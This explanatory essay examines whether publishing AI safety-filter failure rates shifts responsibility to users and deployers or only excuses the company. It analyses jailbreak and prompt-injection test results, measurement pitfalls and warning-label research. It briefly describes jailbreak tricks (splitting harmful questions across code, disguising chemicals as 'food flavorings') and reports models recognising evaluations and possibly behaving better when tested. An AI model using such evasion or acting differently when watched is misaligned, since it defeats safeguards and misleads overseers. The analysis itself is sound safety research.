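# Disclosing a Safety Filter's Failure Rate: Does It Shift Responsibility or Only Excuse the Company?

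## What a safety filter's failure rate is and what admitting it could do

A safety filter is any safeguard meant to stop an AI system from helping with something harmful, whether in the request, the system's answer or an action it takes on a computer. Some filters are built into the system, as when developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for self-harm instructions. Others are separate programs that check each exchange and block harmful ones. All of them let some harmful material through. The residual failure rate is the share of cases that a filter should stop but does not, once every safeguard is in place.

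AI companies now publish how often their filters fail and warn that their products make mistakes. Some have pointed to their warnings after someone was harmed. Such admissions can give other people a real chance to protect themselves, but they can also put the company in a better position to answer complaints without helping anyone else.

### How a filter works and how it fails

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such filter. Fable 5 is one of the most capable models in Anthropic's Claude family of AI models. A classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories, screens for biology tasks that Anthropic restricts. When it detects one, a model with less biological ability answers the user instead. Anthropic's engineers write rules for what counts as restricted, produce training examples from those rules, and train the classifier on them.

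Such a filter can matter a great deal. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells a later version of the same model under two names. Fable and Mythos share an identical underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Filters make two kinds of error. A missed harm (a false negative) is a harmful request or reply that the filter fails to stop. Wrongful blocking (a false positive) is the refusal of something harmless. For any given classifier, reducing one error increases the other, because the company has to choose how suspicious something must look before the filter blocks it, and a lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent people. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate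 users, including people who only wanted help reading their lab results. By August 2026 it had retrained the classifier and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Better engineering can reduce both errors at once, but at any given moment a filter's failure rate depends partly on the technology and partly on whom the company chooses to inconvenience.

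A filter that never misses is hard to build, partly because the same request can be innocent or dangerous depending on who makes it. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Attackers also adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who split a harmful question across a body of computer code and had the model reassemble it, and others who got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that its answer would look like a recipe. Filters can miss content even when no one is trying to evade them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

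The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of one as of the other. Safeguards can therefore vary widely in strength even if all are imperfect, and a company that says "no filter is perfect" has not addressed whether its own could be much better.

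A published failure rate may be an attack success rate, which testers measure by deliberately trying to defeat the filter. This rate can differ a great deal from the rate at which the filter misses harm in everyday use, where most people are not trying to defeat it.

### Three kinds of admission and their readers

The vaguest kind of admission is the general caveat. On its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI warns users that the chatbot is "not always right" and advises them to check important information elsewhere. Anthropic has a similar page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*. Both pages are about false answers, such as an invented quotation or an out-of-date fact, rather than harmful replies that a filter should have stopped, so readers learn little about the filter from them.

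A company can instead state the conditions under which its safeguards weaken, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it acknowledged that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. This is more useful because a user or a user's parent can notice a long conversation.

The third kind is a numerical rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how often Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help in tests of single harmful requests. The rate was about 5.3% when testers reached the model through the programming interface with no added instructions, and about 0.5% with the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app. Neither figure is a residual failure rate, because Anthropic ran the tests without some of the safeguards it adds in production.

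*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, civil-society groups and future auditors among the possible readers of such a document. These readers can use the same number in very different ways. A deployer is a company that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it built the model. Its engineers can learn from the gap between 5.3% and 0.5% that the added instructions provide much of the protection, and they can write their own instructions or add a second filter. Researchers can check the figure by running their own attacks. Regulators can compare it with what the company promised; Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has to satisfy.

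Ordinary users can do less with a published failure rate than any other readers. The system card runs to more than 200 pages, and presumably few people who open the app to ask about a rash have read it. Even someone who had read it could not adjust the filter, and might well not recognise a failure during a conversation. Yet informing these users is one official reason for publishing. The US standards agency NIST defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment and, as Samadi reports, says that documenting it informs end users about the harm they might meet.

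### Shifting responsibility and excusing the company

The word "responsibility" has at least three meanings, and people arguing about disclosure tend to switch between them. It can mean the duty to prevent a future harm, moral blame for a past one, or legal liability, which determines who pays or suffers a penalty.

Blame, a duty to fix the problem, and legal liability often occur without one another. The new owner of a house with rotten stairs has a duty to repair them but is not to blame for the rot. An adult who sees a stranger's child drowning in shallow water and walks on deserves blame, but in most American states is not legally liable to the family. A manufacturer whose product left the factory with a flaw is generally liable in the United States for the injuries it causes, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care and nobody would blame it.

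Admitting a failure rate could shift responsibility or excuse the company. Shifting responsibility means giving someone else a real share of the duty to prevent a harm or pay for it. A deployer takes on such a share when it learns where a model is weak and agrees by contract to guard against that weakness and cover the losses. Excusing the company means reducing its blame or liability without making anyone else able to prevent the harm.

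A one-sentence warning can shift responsibility or only excuse the company, as two ladders illustrate. The label on one ladder reads "Maximum load 110 kg." Every ladder breaks under some weight, and the maker cannot know who will climb this one or what they will carry, but the buyer does. If the buyer climbs it with a sack of roof tiles, for a total load of 150 kg, and it breaks, most people would rightly put much of the responsibility on the buyer, because the label gave the buyer the information needed to avoid the accident.

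Now suppose the maker of another ladder knows that one rung is weak and prints "A rung may break" on the side. This warning is as short and true as the load limit, but the buyer can only act on it by not using the ladder, while the maker could have replaced the rung. If the warning reduces what the maker owes after a fall, it excuses the maker without making anyone safer.

The cases in between are closer to what AI companies publish. "Do not step on the fourth rung" is a warning the buyer can follow, so some of the duty moves to the buyer, although replacing the rung would still have been better and a neighbour who borrows the ladder may not see the label. OpenAI's statement about long conversations resembles this warning. "One in 500 of our ladders has a weak rung" could help a shopper choose between brands, provided the other brands publish a comparable number, but it doesn't help someone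 already standing on the ladder. A user given a numerical failure rate is in roughly that position. A general caveat, at its worst, is equivalent to "A rung may break."

These cases differ in how much the reader can do with the warning and how easily the maker could have removed the danger instead. Neither depends on whether the warning is true, so a company can be honest about a failure rate and still shift no responsibility.

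The ladder analogy is too favorable to AI companies in one respect, because the person who reads a ladder's label is usually the person who would fall. When a biology filter fails, the user may have wanted it to fail, and the victims may be people who have never used the app. A warning to users cannot shift any duty onto those victims. When a self-harm filter fails, the user is the victim but may be in no condition to take precautions. A warning works best for a calm adult who bears the risk personally, and many of the failures that worry people most do not involve such a person.

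### The case for each answer

Those who think disclosure shifts responsibility can argue that every filter fails sometimes, whether or not the company discloses how often. People accept risks from cars, medicines and power tools when they know roughly what the risks are, and a company that hides its filter's failure rate keeps them from deciding whether to accept that risk.

Stricter filtering also makes a system less useful, mostly for people who are doing nothing wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the system handed roughly 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, to a weaker model. A chemistry teacher might reasonably prefer a looser filter and a known risk. Publishing the weak points also lets people take precautions. A parent can check on a conversation that has gone on for hours, a deployer can add protection,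 and a regulator can demand to know why a competitor does better. On this view, someone who received a clear warning, had a real alternative and went ahead anyway is partly responsible for the result, and denying that would treat adults as children.

Sceptics answer that the company still controls much of the remaining risk. Anthropic chose where to draw the line in biology and later moved it. OpenAI, in the same post that admitted the misses, said it was adjusting the thresholds at which its protections trigger. The fortyfold gap that UK AISI measured also suggests some developers could do far better than they do. If a company could reasonably lower its failure rate but publishes the rate instead, it is presenting a danger it knows of and could reduce as one that the user has accepted.

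Sceptics also doubt that warnings make users more careful, as they are meant to. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than participants who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The experiment was about flattery, so applying it to filter failures is an inference, but it gives reason to doubt that reading a warning protects people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a worse possibility, that users may take a disclaimer as a sign of candour and trust the system more.

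The two camps disagree more about whether publishing a failure rate should reduce what the company owes than about whether to publish it. A sceptic can want every figure published, because deployers and regulators can use it, and still insist that the company owes injured users exactly what it owed before. A defender of disclosure can agree that a warning label on a ladder is no substitute for replacing a faulty rung when the replacement costs two dollars. The hard cases are those where the company could reduce the failure only by spending heavily or turning away many harmless requests, and where the reader of the disclosure can reduce the risk only a little. A large share of filter failures are probably of this kind.

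Several bodies of law and research bear on those cases. In product liability law, courts decide whether a product had a design defect, meaning a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, and whether its maker failed to give an adequate warning. Contract law governs how far a company can limit its liability through the terms users accept when they sign up. Consumer-protection law forbids deception, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Eight other states announced their own suits against the company in a single day that October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another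 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Outside the law, computer scientists have developed ways to measure how well filters withstand attacks. Psychologists have tested whether people heed warnings and how disclosure changes the discloser's behaviour. Medical ethics has the most developed account of informed consent, the voluntary authorisation of a risk by a competent person who understands both the risk and the alternatives. Cigarette tar ratings and the rates at which social media companies say their users see harmful posts are precedents for publishing a reassuring number about a harmful product.

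## How the failure rate is measured and what the figure leaves out

To measure a filter's failure rate, testers collect harmful requests or attacks, run them against the AI system, decide which answers count as failures, and divide the failures by the total. Every step involves choices, most of them made by the company, and two careful teams could easily get rates ten times apart for the same filter. A parent or business customer who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it applies to their own situation.

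### Choosing the test cases

Ideally, testers would randomly sample the harmful requests that real users send, but this is difficult because such requests are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It compares looking for these conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

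Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million chats a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful chats. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 900 harmful chats and about 10,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers could sort through the flagged chats, but they would never see the 100 harmful chats the detector missed. If the detector works much like the filter, it will often miss the same chats the filter missed, and the measured failure rate will be too low.

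Companies do much of their testing on cases they have written or selected. For Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, Anthropic used prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave some harmful help on 3.7% of them when testers used the programming interface and added no instructions. That average doesn't show how the failure rate varies by topic. In separate results under the same conditions, the rate was 3.1% for prompts about disordered eating and zero for prompts about child safety. A test set with more child-safety prompts would therefore probably have produced a lower overall rate.

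Testers may also pick hard cases. OpenAI scored an updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad replies. The model's replies met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. Hard cases are useful because engineers can't tell whether a new model is better from a test that every model passes. But OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

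Whether a test case is a single message or a whole conversation can matter even more. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, the model's reply was harmful about 0.7% of the time. When a simulated user kept talking, the model fell short in 31% of conversations, give or take nine percentage points. (Both figures are for the programming interface without added instructions. With the instructions from Anthropic's consumer app, they were zero and 10%.)

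We should expect some increase, because a longer conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. But if each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 50 replies to reach 31%, and the test conversations were probably shorter than that. A stricter standard presumably explains part of the remaining gap. A single reply passes if it is harmless, while a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, and the weaknesses Anthropic describes include rambling answers and speculation about diagnoses as well as more dangerous content. Long conversations also seem inherently harder. OpenAI describes warning signs that are subtle and spread across many messages. For a parent worried about a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night, the 31% or the 10% is much closer to the relevant figure than the 0.7%, although neither is an estimate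 of how often such a teenager would come to harm.

The choice of test cases also affects the failure rates measured for deliberate attacks. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working. The 1,130 attacks in this test came out of a public competition, and the testers kept attacks that worked well across different models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models attacked in the competition, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score is not directly comparable with the others. A fixed list of attacks can also make a filter look more effective than it is, because real attackers adapt to the system. Anthropic acknowledges this and also runs tests with attackers that refine their attempts as they go.

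### Running the test

The same model can have very different failure rates in different products. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. A business that wants an AI agent to click through its accounting software would make a serious mistake by relying on the coding figure.

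Testers also have to decide which safeguards to switch on. Anthropic left some production safeguards out of its harmful-request tests of Opus 5, as it did with Fable 5.1. The consumer app's instructions cut the failure rate on single harmful prompts from 3.7% to 1.5%. Real-time monitoring would presumably cut it further, but the published figures don't show by how much. Anthropic did measure an extra layer of protection in a separate test of prompt injection in coding, where attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts without that layer and 0.18% with it.

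The tested version may differ slightly from the one customers get. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 to test how well the model's cybersecurity safeguards resist attack, and says it is confident that the results carry over. That may well be right, but a company can also adjust a filter after publishing its failure rate, and the old figure then no longer describes the filter in use.

Some models recognise that they are being tested, which could change their behaviour. Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model is treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little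 or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

Those audits cover the model's general conduct. Awareness of testing probably matters much less for a separate classifier that only sorts text. But if the safety filter is the model's own trained refusals, and the model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, its failure rate will be lower in the laboratory than in use. Correcting for this requires knowing the size of the effect, which may become harder to measure. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

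### Grading the answers

In some tests, a program can check the outcome. Anthropic's browser tests, for example, check whether an injected instruction succeeded, which leaves little room for argument. Scoring replies in conversations about suicide requires judgement, and qualified people disagree. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate model replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time.

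Companies often use an AI model as the grader, because it can read thousands of answers cheaply. OpenAI's 91% is an automated score of this kind. Any grader, human or machine, makes two kinds of mistake: it passes some bad answers and fails some good ones. Together they give

measured failure rate = (true rate × share of bad answers caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly failed).

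Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of bad answers but wrongly fails 2% of good ones. The measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If the true rate were 20%, the same grader would produce a measured rate of 19.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. A lenient grader that never fails a good answer but catches only 60% of bad ones would understate the rate, turning a true 1% into 0.6%. Grading errors of a percentage point or two therefore distort very low failure rates the most, and those are the rates a company would most like to advertise.

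### From a rate to a number of misses

A low failure rate can still mean many failures if enough people use the product. The expected number is

expected misses = uses × share harmful × miss rate.

Results from Anthropic for its first Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, provide a convenient miss rate, although the company has since replaced that version. Jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. If a service handles 10 million chats a day, 1 in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 4.4% of those, then

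10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.044 = 44 misses a day.

The company could accurately say that this filter misses 4.4% of harmful chats, fails in about 1 of every 227,000 chats, or lets through about 16,000 harmful chats a year. These descriptions differ only in the denominator, but they would leave most readers with very different impressions.

The estimate of 44 missed chats a day depends on the filter's miss rate and the share of chats that are harmful. Anthropic measured the 4.4% miss rate on deliberate attacks, not on everyday use. The share of harmful chats is even less certain, for the reasons OpenAI gives about rare events. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same filter would miss 440 chats a day.

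OpenAI's figures on users in distress show how easily this multiplication can go wrong. Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The updated model fell short on 9% of the hard test cases. Multiplying 9% by all million users gives 90,000 failures a week, but this wrongly treats every user as a person in crisis. Multiplying 9% by the 1,500 gives a more sensible 135, but this assumes that ordinary conversations about suicide are as difficult as the test cases, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Ordinary conversations are probably easier, which would make 135 too high. But someone in distress may send dozens of messages in a week, and each reply is another chance to fail. A reply that does "not fully comply" with OpenAI's standards may also be clumsy rather than dangerous. People outside the company can't work out the combined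 effect of these factors from the published figures.

Failure figures can differ in what they count as a failure, as well as in the total they divide by. The older figure, 4.4%, is the share of jailbreaks that worked. When Anthropic tested its next generation of classifiers, it counted the serious weaknesses that testers discovered, and attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. The new system is very likely much stronger, but these two numbers can't establish by how much. A 4.4% success rate over the same number of attempts would have meant about 8,700 successes, but this doesn't show that the new filter is 8,700 times better, because an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it many times.

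Wrongful blocking scales the same way. The original classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which would be about 38,000 extra blocked chats a day for a service with 10 million daily chats. Their successors refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use, or about 5,000 a day at the same scale. Because harmless chats are far more common than harmful ones, even a very accurate filter can block many more harmless chats than the number of harmful ones it misses.

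Some testers measure effort instead of percentages. AISI found a fortyfold improvement, which the UK government describes as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of request. This is a good indication of how much effort an attack takes, but it can't be converted into a number of misses.

### Repeated tries

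Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A filter that fails on 2% of single tries has a 26% chance (1 − 0.98^15) of failing at least once in 15 tries. If 2% is instead the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries, the filter fails on only about 0.13% of single tries. A reader who sees "2%" without the number of tries can't tell which of these filters the company has built.

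The system card that Anthropic published with Opus 5 contains such a figure. On the prompt injection test with 1,130 attacks, the chance of a successful attack within 15 tries was 2.0%. Anthropic also gives the rate for a single try, 0.2%, so readers can check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has similar figures for an older model. The table compares the measured rates with those that independent tries would have produced.

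| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Predicted if tries were independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |

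The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every row, most likely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose nine out of ten situations are completely secure, and attacks on the tenth succeed on 20% of tries. The average success rate is 2% per try, so the formula predicts a 26% chance of success within 15 tries. But an attacker facing one of the ten at random would succeed only about 10% of the time, because repeated tries never work in the other nine.

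Anthropic's more detailed results for Opus 5 fit this explanation. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. Successes were even more concentrated in the tests where the model operated a computer directly. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The 0.54% average therefore combines a success rate of about 7.5% in that scenario with zero in the other 13.

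This affects whether a disclosure can shift responsibility. Deployers have good reason to add protection or keep the agent away from sensitive accounts if their product resembles the weak scenario, but much less if it resembles the others. To act on the result, they would need to know which kind of scenario failed. Anthropic gives the count but doesn't identify the scenario, perhaps because the detail would also help attackers.

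Real attacks depart from the formula in other ways. Attackers who learn from each failure are more likely to succeed on later tries than on their first, but a company may notice the repeated attempts and cut off the account. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise directly on the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Its adaptive tests may well overstate a typical attacker's success rate, though perhaps not that of an unusually skilled and patient one.

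### When a test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures is more reassuring the larger it is. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure, since 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate after such a result is therefore about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If a service receives 1,000 harmful chats a day, a filter that passed all 1,000 tests could still miss about three of them a day. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

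In Anthropic's browser tests with its strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.23% on the attack success rate. But the other tests suggest that successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. If so, ten attempts in one scenario provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten scenarios. Counting only the 129 scenarios gives a bound of 2.3%, which seems the safer figure to use. Even that bound applies only to web pages and attacks similar to those in the test.

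Small samples also make some figures less precise than they look. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in a later test of the same kind. If the earlier test was the same size, a successful attack in one more scenario would have raised the rate by seven percentage points. Opus 5's 69% success rate in long conversations about self-harm has a margin of error of nine points, and the 63% for another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, has a margin of ten, so the test can't reliably rank the two.

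A reported failure rate of zero also depends on how much effort testers put into finding failures. Two outside firms tried to get past Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards using the same set of tasks. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none of them, while Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one. If Anthropic had hired only 10a Labs, it could truthfully have reported that outside experts found no way past the safeguards. Running more tests reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for test cases that are too easy, a grader that is too lenient, or a model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test.

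### What the companies publish and omit

Anthropic's disclosure for Opus 5 is unusually detailed. It reports results separately for single messages and conversations, and for the API and the consumer app. For prompt injection, it gives the number of scenarios and attempts, and it reports several results with and without extra safeguards. The company has kept up this practice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a newer card that again has separate sections on safeguards, agent safety and prompt injection.

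Anthropic also compares its models with competitors' on the prompt injection test, where attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that publishes a comparison its own product wins deserves some suspicion, but the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government testing institutes and other AI developers helped build this test. Anthropic also ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the rival models may have had some. The comparison seems to be decent evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better than those two models, but it is very weak evidence of how they compare on self-harm or biology.

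In its October 2025 disclosure, OpenAI used real traffic to estimate how often users show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and emotional dependence. It also estimated that its update had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in that traffic by 65%, but it gave no starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and someone deciding whether to let a vulnerable relative use the product would want to know which.

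Neither company makes it easy to follow progress over time. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it keeps updating the tests, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Updating a test is usually sensible because old tests become too easy, but it means a lower failure rate in this year's document may not reflect a better filter. The safest comparisons are between models the company has tested on the same version.

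The larger omission is the data an outsider would need to work out how many harmful replies OpenAI's or Anthropic's product gives in a day. OpenAI published the share of users and messages showing signs of distress, but not how often its model responds badly to them in ordinary use. Anthropic published failure rates under many test conditions, but its harmful-request results don't include the share of real chats that resemble the test cases, or the failure rate with every production safeguard running. The companies could probably make a rough estimate, since they, unlike their customers, can study their own traffic and measure their complete systems.

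## Whether warnings change what users do

Even a complete and accurate failure rate protects users only if it changes what they do. Researchers have spent decades testing when warnings work on products such as pesticides, cigarettes and medicines. Warnings often change behaviour, usually by a modest amount. They seem to work best when the reader can take an easy, specific precaution, but a filter's failure rate rarely comes with one.

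### From noticing a warning to acting on it

Researchers who study warnings often use the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which traces a warning from the people who issue it to the behaviour of the person who receives it. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) explain that the receiver has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and finally act. If 80% of the users who reached each of these five stages got past it, only about a third of all users (0.8^5) would do what the warning asks.

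Whether people notice a warning depends heavily on where and when it appears. Wogalter and colleagues describe an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. A failure rate in a 200-page system card is very far from the hazard. A banner above the chat window is much closer, but the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. People who know a product well also tend to perceive less risk in it, so someone who has had a thousand harmless conversations with a chatbot is hard to warn. Varying the message helps somewhat. People learned more about the hazards of alcohol when researchers rotated several warnings on labels than when they used a single one.

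Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, reports that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones, and specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor". A failure rate is hard to disclose both briefly and specifically. "Our filter misses 2% of attacks" is short enough, but readers can't tell what it means without the number of tries and the test conditions, which take far more than ten words to explain.

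People may also understand a warning but not believe it. Frequent drinkers are likely to know what alcohol labels say, but they find the labels less believable than other people do. AI companies may weaken belief in their own warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, points out that the organisation posting a disclaimer also markets the system, and promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the scepticism the disclaimer is meant to raise.

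Finally, for a warning to work, complying has to be easy. In one experiment, a sign saying that a door was broken and could cause injury had almost no effect unless another door was only several feet away. Signs about eye injuries led more racquetball players to wear goggles, but only where goggles were available right beside the court.

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning include a signal word such as "DANGER", a description of the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. OpenAI's help page about ChatGPT's mistakes covers the hazard and the instructions. A statement that a filter misses 2% of harmful requests covers only the hazard, and the only obvious instruction the company could add for most users is not to use the product.

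### How much product warnings change behaviour

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated how much warnings change behaviour. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, summarise one by Cox and colleagues (1997), which covered 15 studies and 79 comparisons between people who saw a warning and people who didn't. Warnings increased compliance by 15.7% on average. If that figure is in percentage points, roughly one extra person in six behaved safely because of the warning. But in a third of the comparisons, the warning had no effect or made behaviour less safe.

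A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), used 243 results from 66 articles and separated labels meant to get people to use a product safely from labels meant to get them to use less of it or stop. The correlation between seeing a label and behaving as intended was 0.39 for safe use and 0.18 for cutting down or stopping. As a rough illustration, if half the participants see a label and half of all participants behave as intended, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 70% do so with a label and 30% without one, while 0.18 means 59% and 41%.

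Advice to check a chatbot's answers resembles a label that explains how to use a product safely. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations implies different advice, which is to talk to the chatbot for less time. Fewer people will probably follow that advice, and those who most need to may find it hardest to stop talking to the chatbot.

The 2017 results also suggest that people don't always go through the stages in order. Safe-use labels had a larger effect on behaviour (0.39) than on people's judgements (0.21), which would be odd if a warning had to change someone's mind before changing their behaviour. Perhaps these labels work partly as reminders. A person who already believes drain cleaner burns skin may only need a prompt to put on gloves. A warning under a chatbot's answer could work the same way for users who already know chatbots make things up.

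These estimates may be too optimistic about ordinary use. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Don’t look here* notes that much of the research on risk warnings in advertising relies on what people say about a warning in a laboratory rather than what they do. Wogalter and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often measure intentions because measuring compliance is expensive or risky, and that hardly anyone has tested the warnings on real products.

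Andrews summarises a meta-analysis by Argo and Main, covering more than 44 studies, as finding that people complied more when complying was more burdensome and when they knew the product better. Both results conflict with either the findings that Wogalter and colleagues review or the experiments with doors and goggles. Experiments that vary the burden directly seem to be better evidence of its effect, because studies of burdensome precautions may differ from studies of easy ones in many other ways, including how dangerous the product is.

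When the same warning covers large and small risks, people who pay attention to it may overreact, and people who see it everywhere may learn to ignore it. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, compare some warning systems to a village alarm that sounds the same for a wolf as for a puppy. Their main example is California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A product can need a warning if it creates a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, while the risk from smoking is more than 10,000 times greater. When researchers showed consumers a warning of this kind for breakfast cereal, 69% thought it implied the same risk as the warning on 1966 cigarette packs. Robinson and colleagues also speculate that each new warning draws attention away from older ones. A chatbot that shows the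 same caveat under a pancake recipe and a question about mixing medicines has the wolf-or-puppy problem on a small scale.

An effective warning can also do harm if it frightens off people who would have benefited from the product. Robinson and colleagues count the gains from people who rightly stop using a product, then subtract the losses from people who wrongly stop and the discomfort of those who keep using it. In 2001 the US government advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid fish that are high in mercury. Households in the target group cut back on all seafood, including fish that would have been good for them, and lost an estimated $30 per household in health. If they had switched to low-mercury fish instead, they would have gained an estimated $587. A warning about a chatbot could similarly put people off good answers as well as bad ones.

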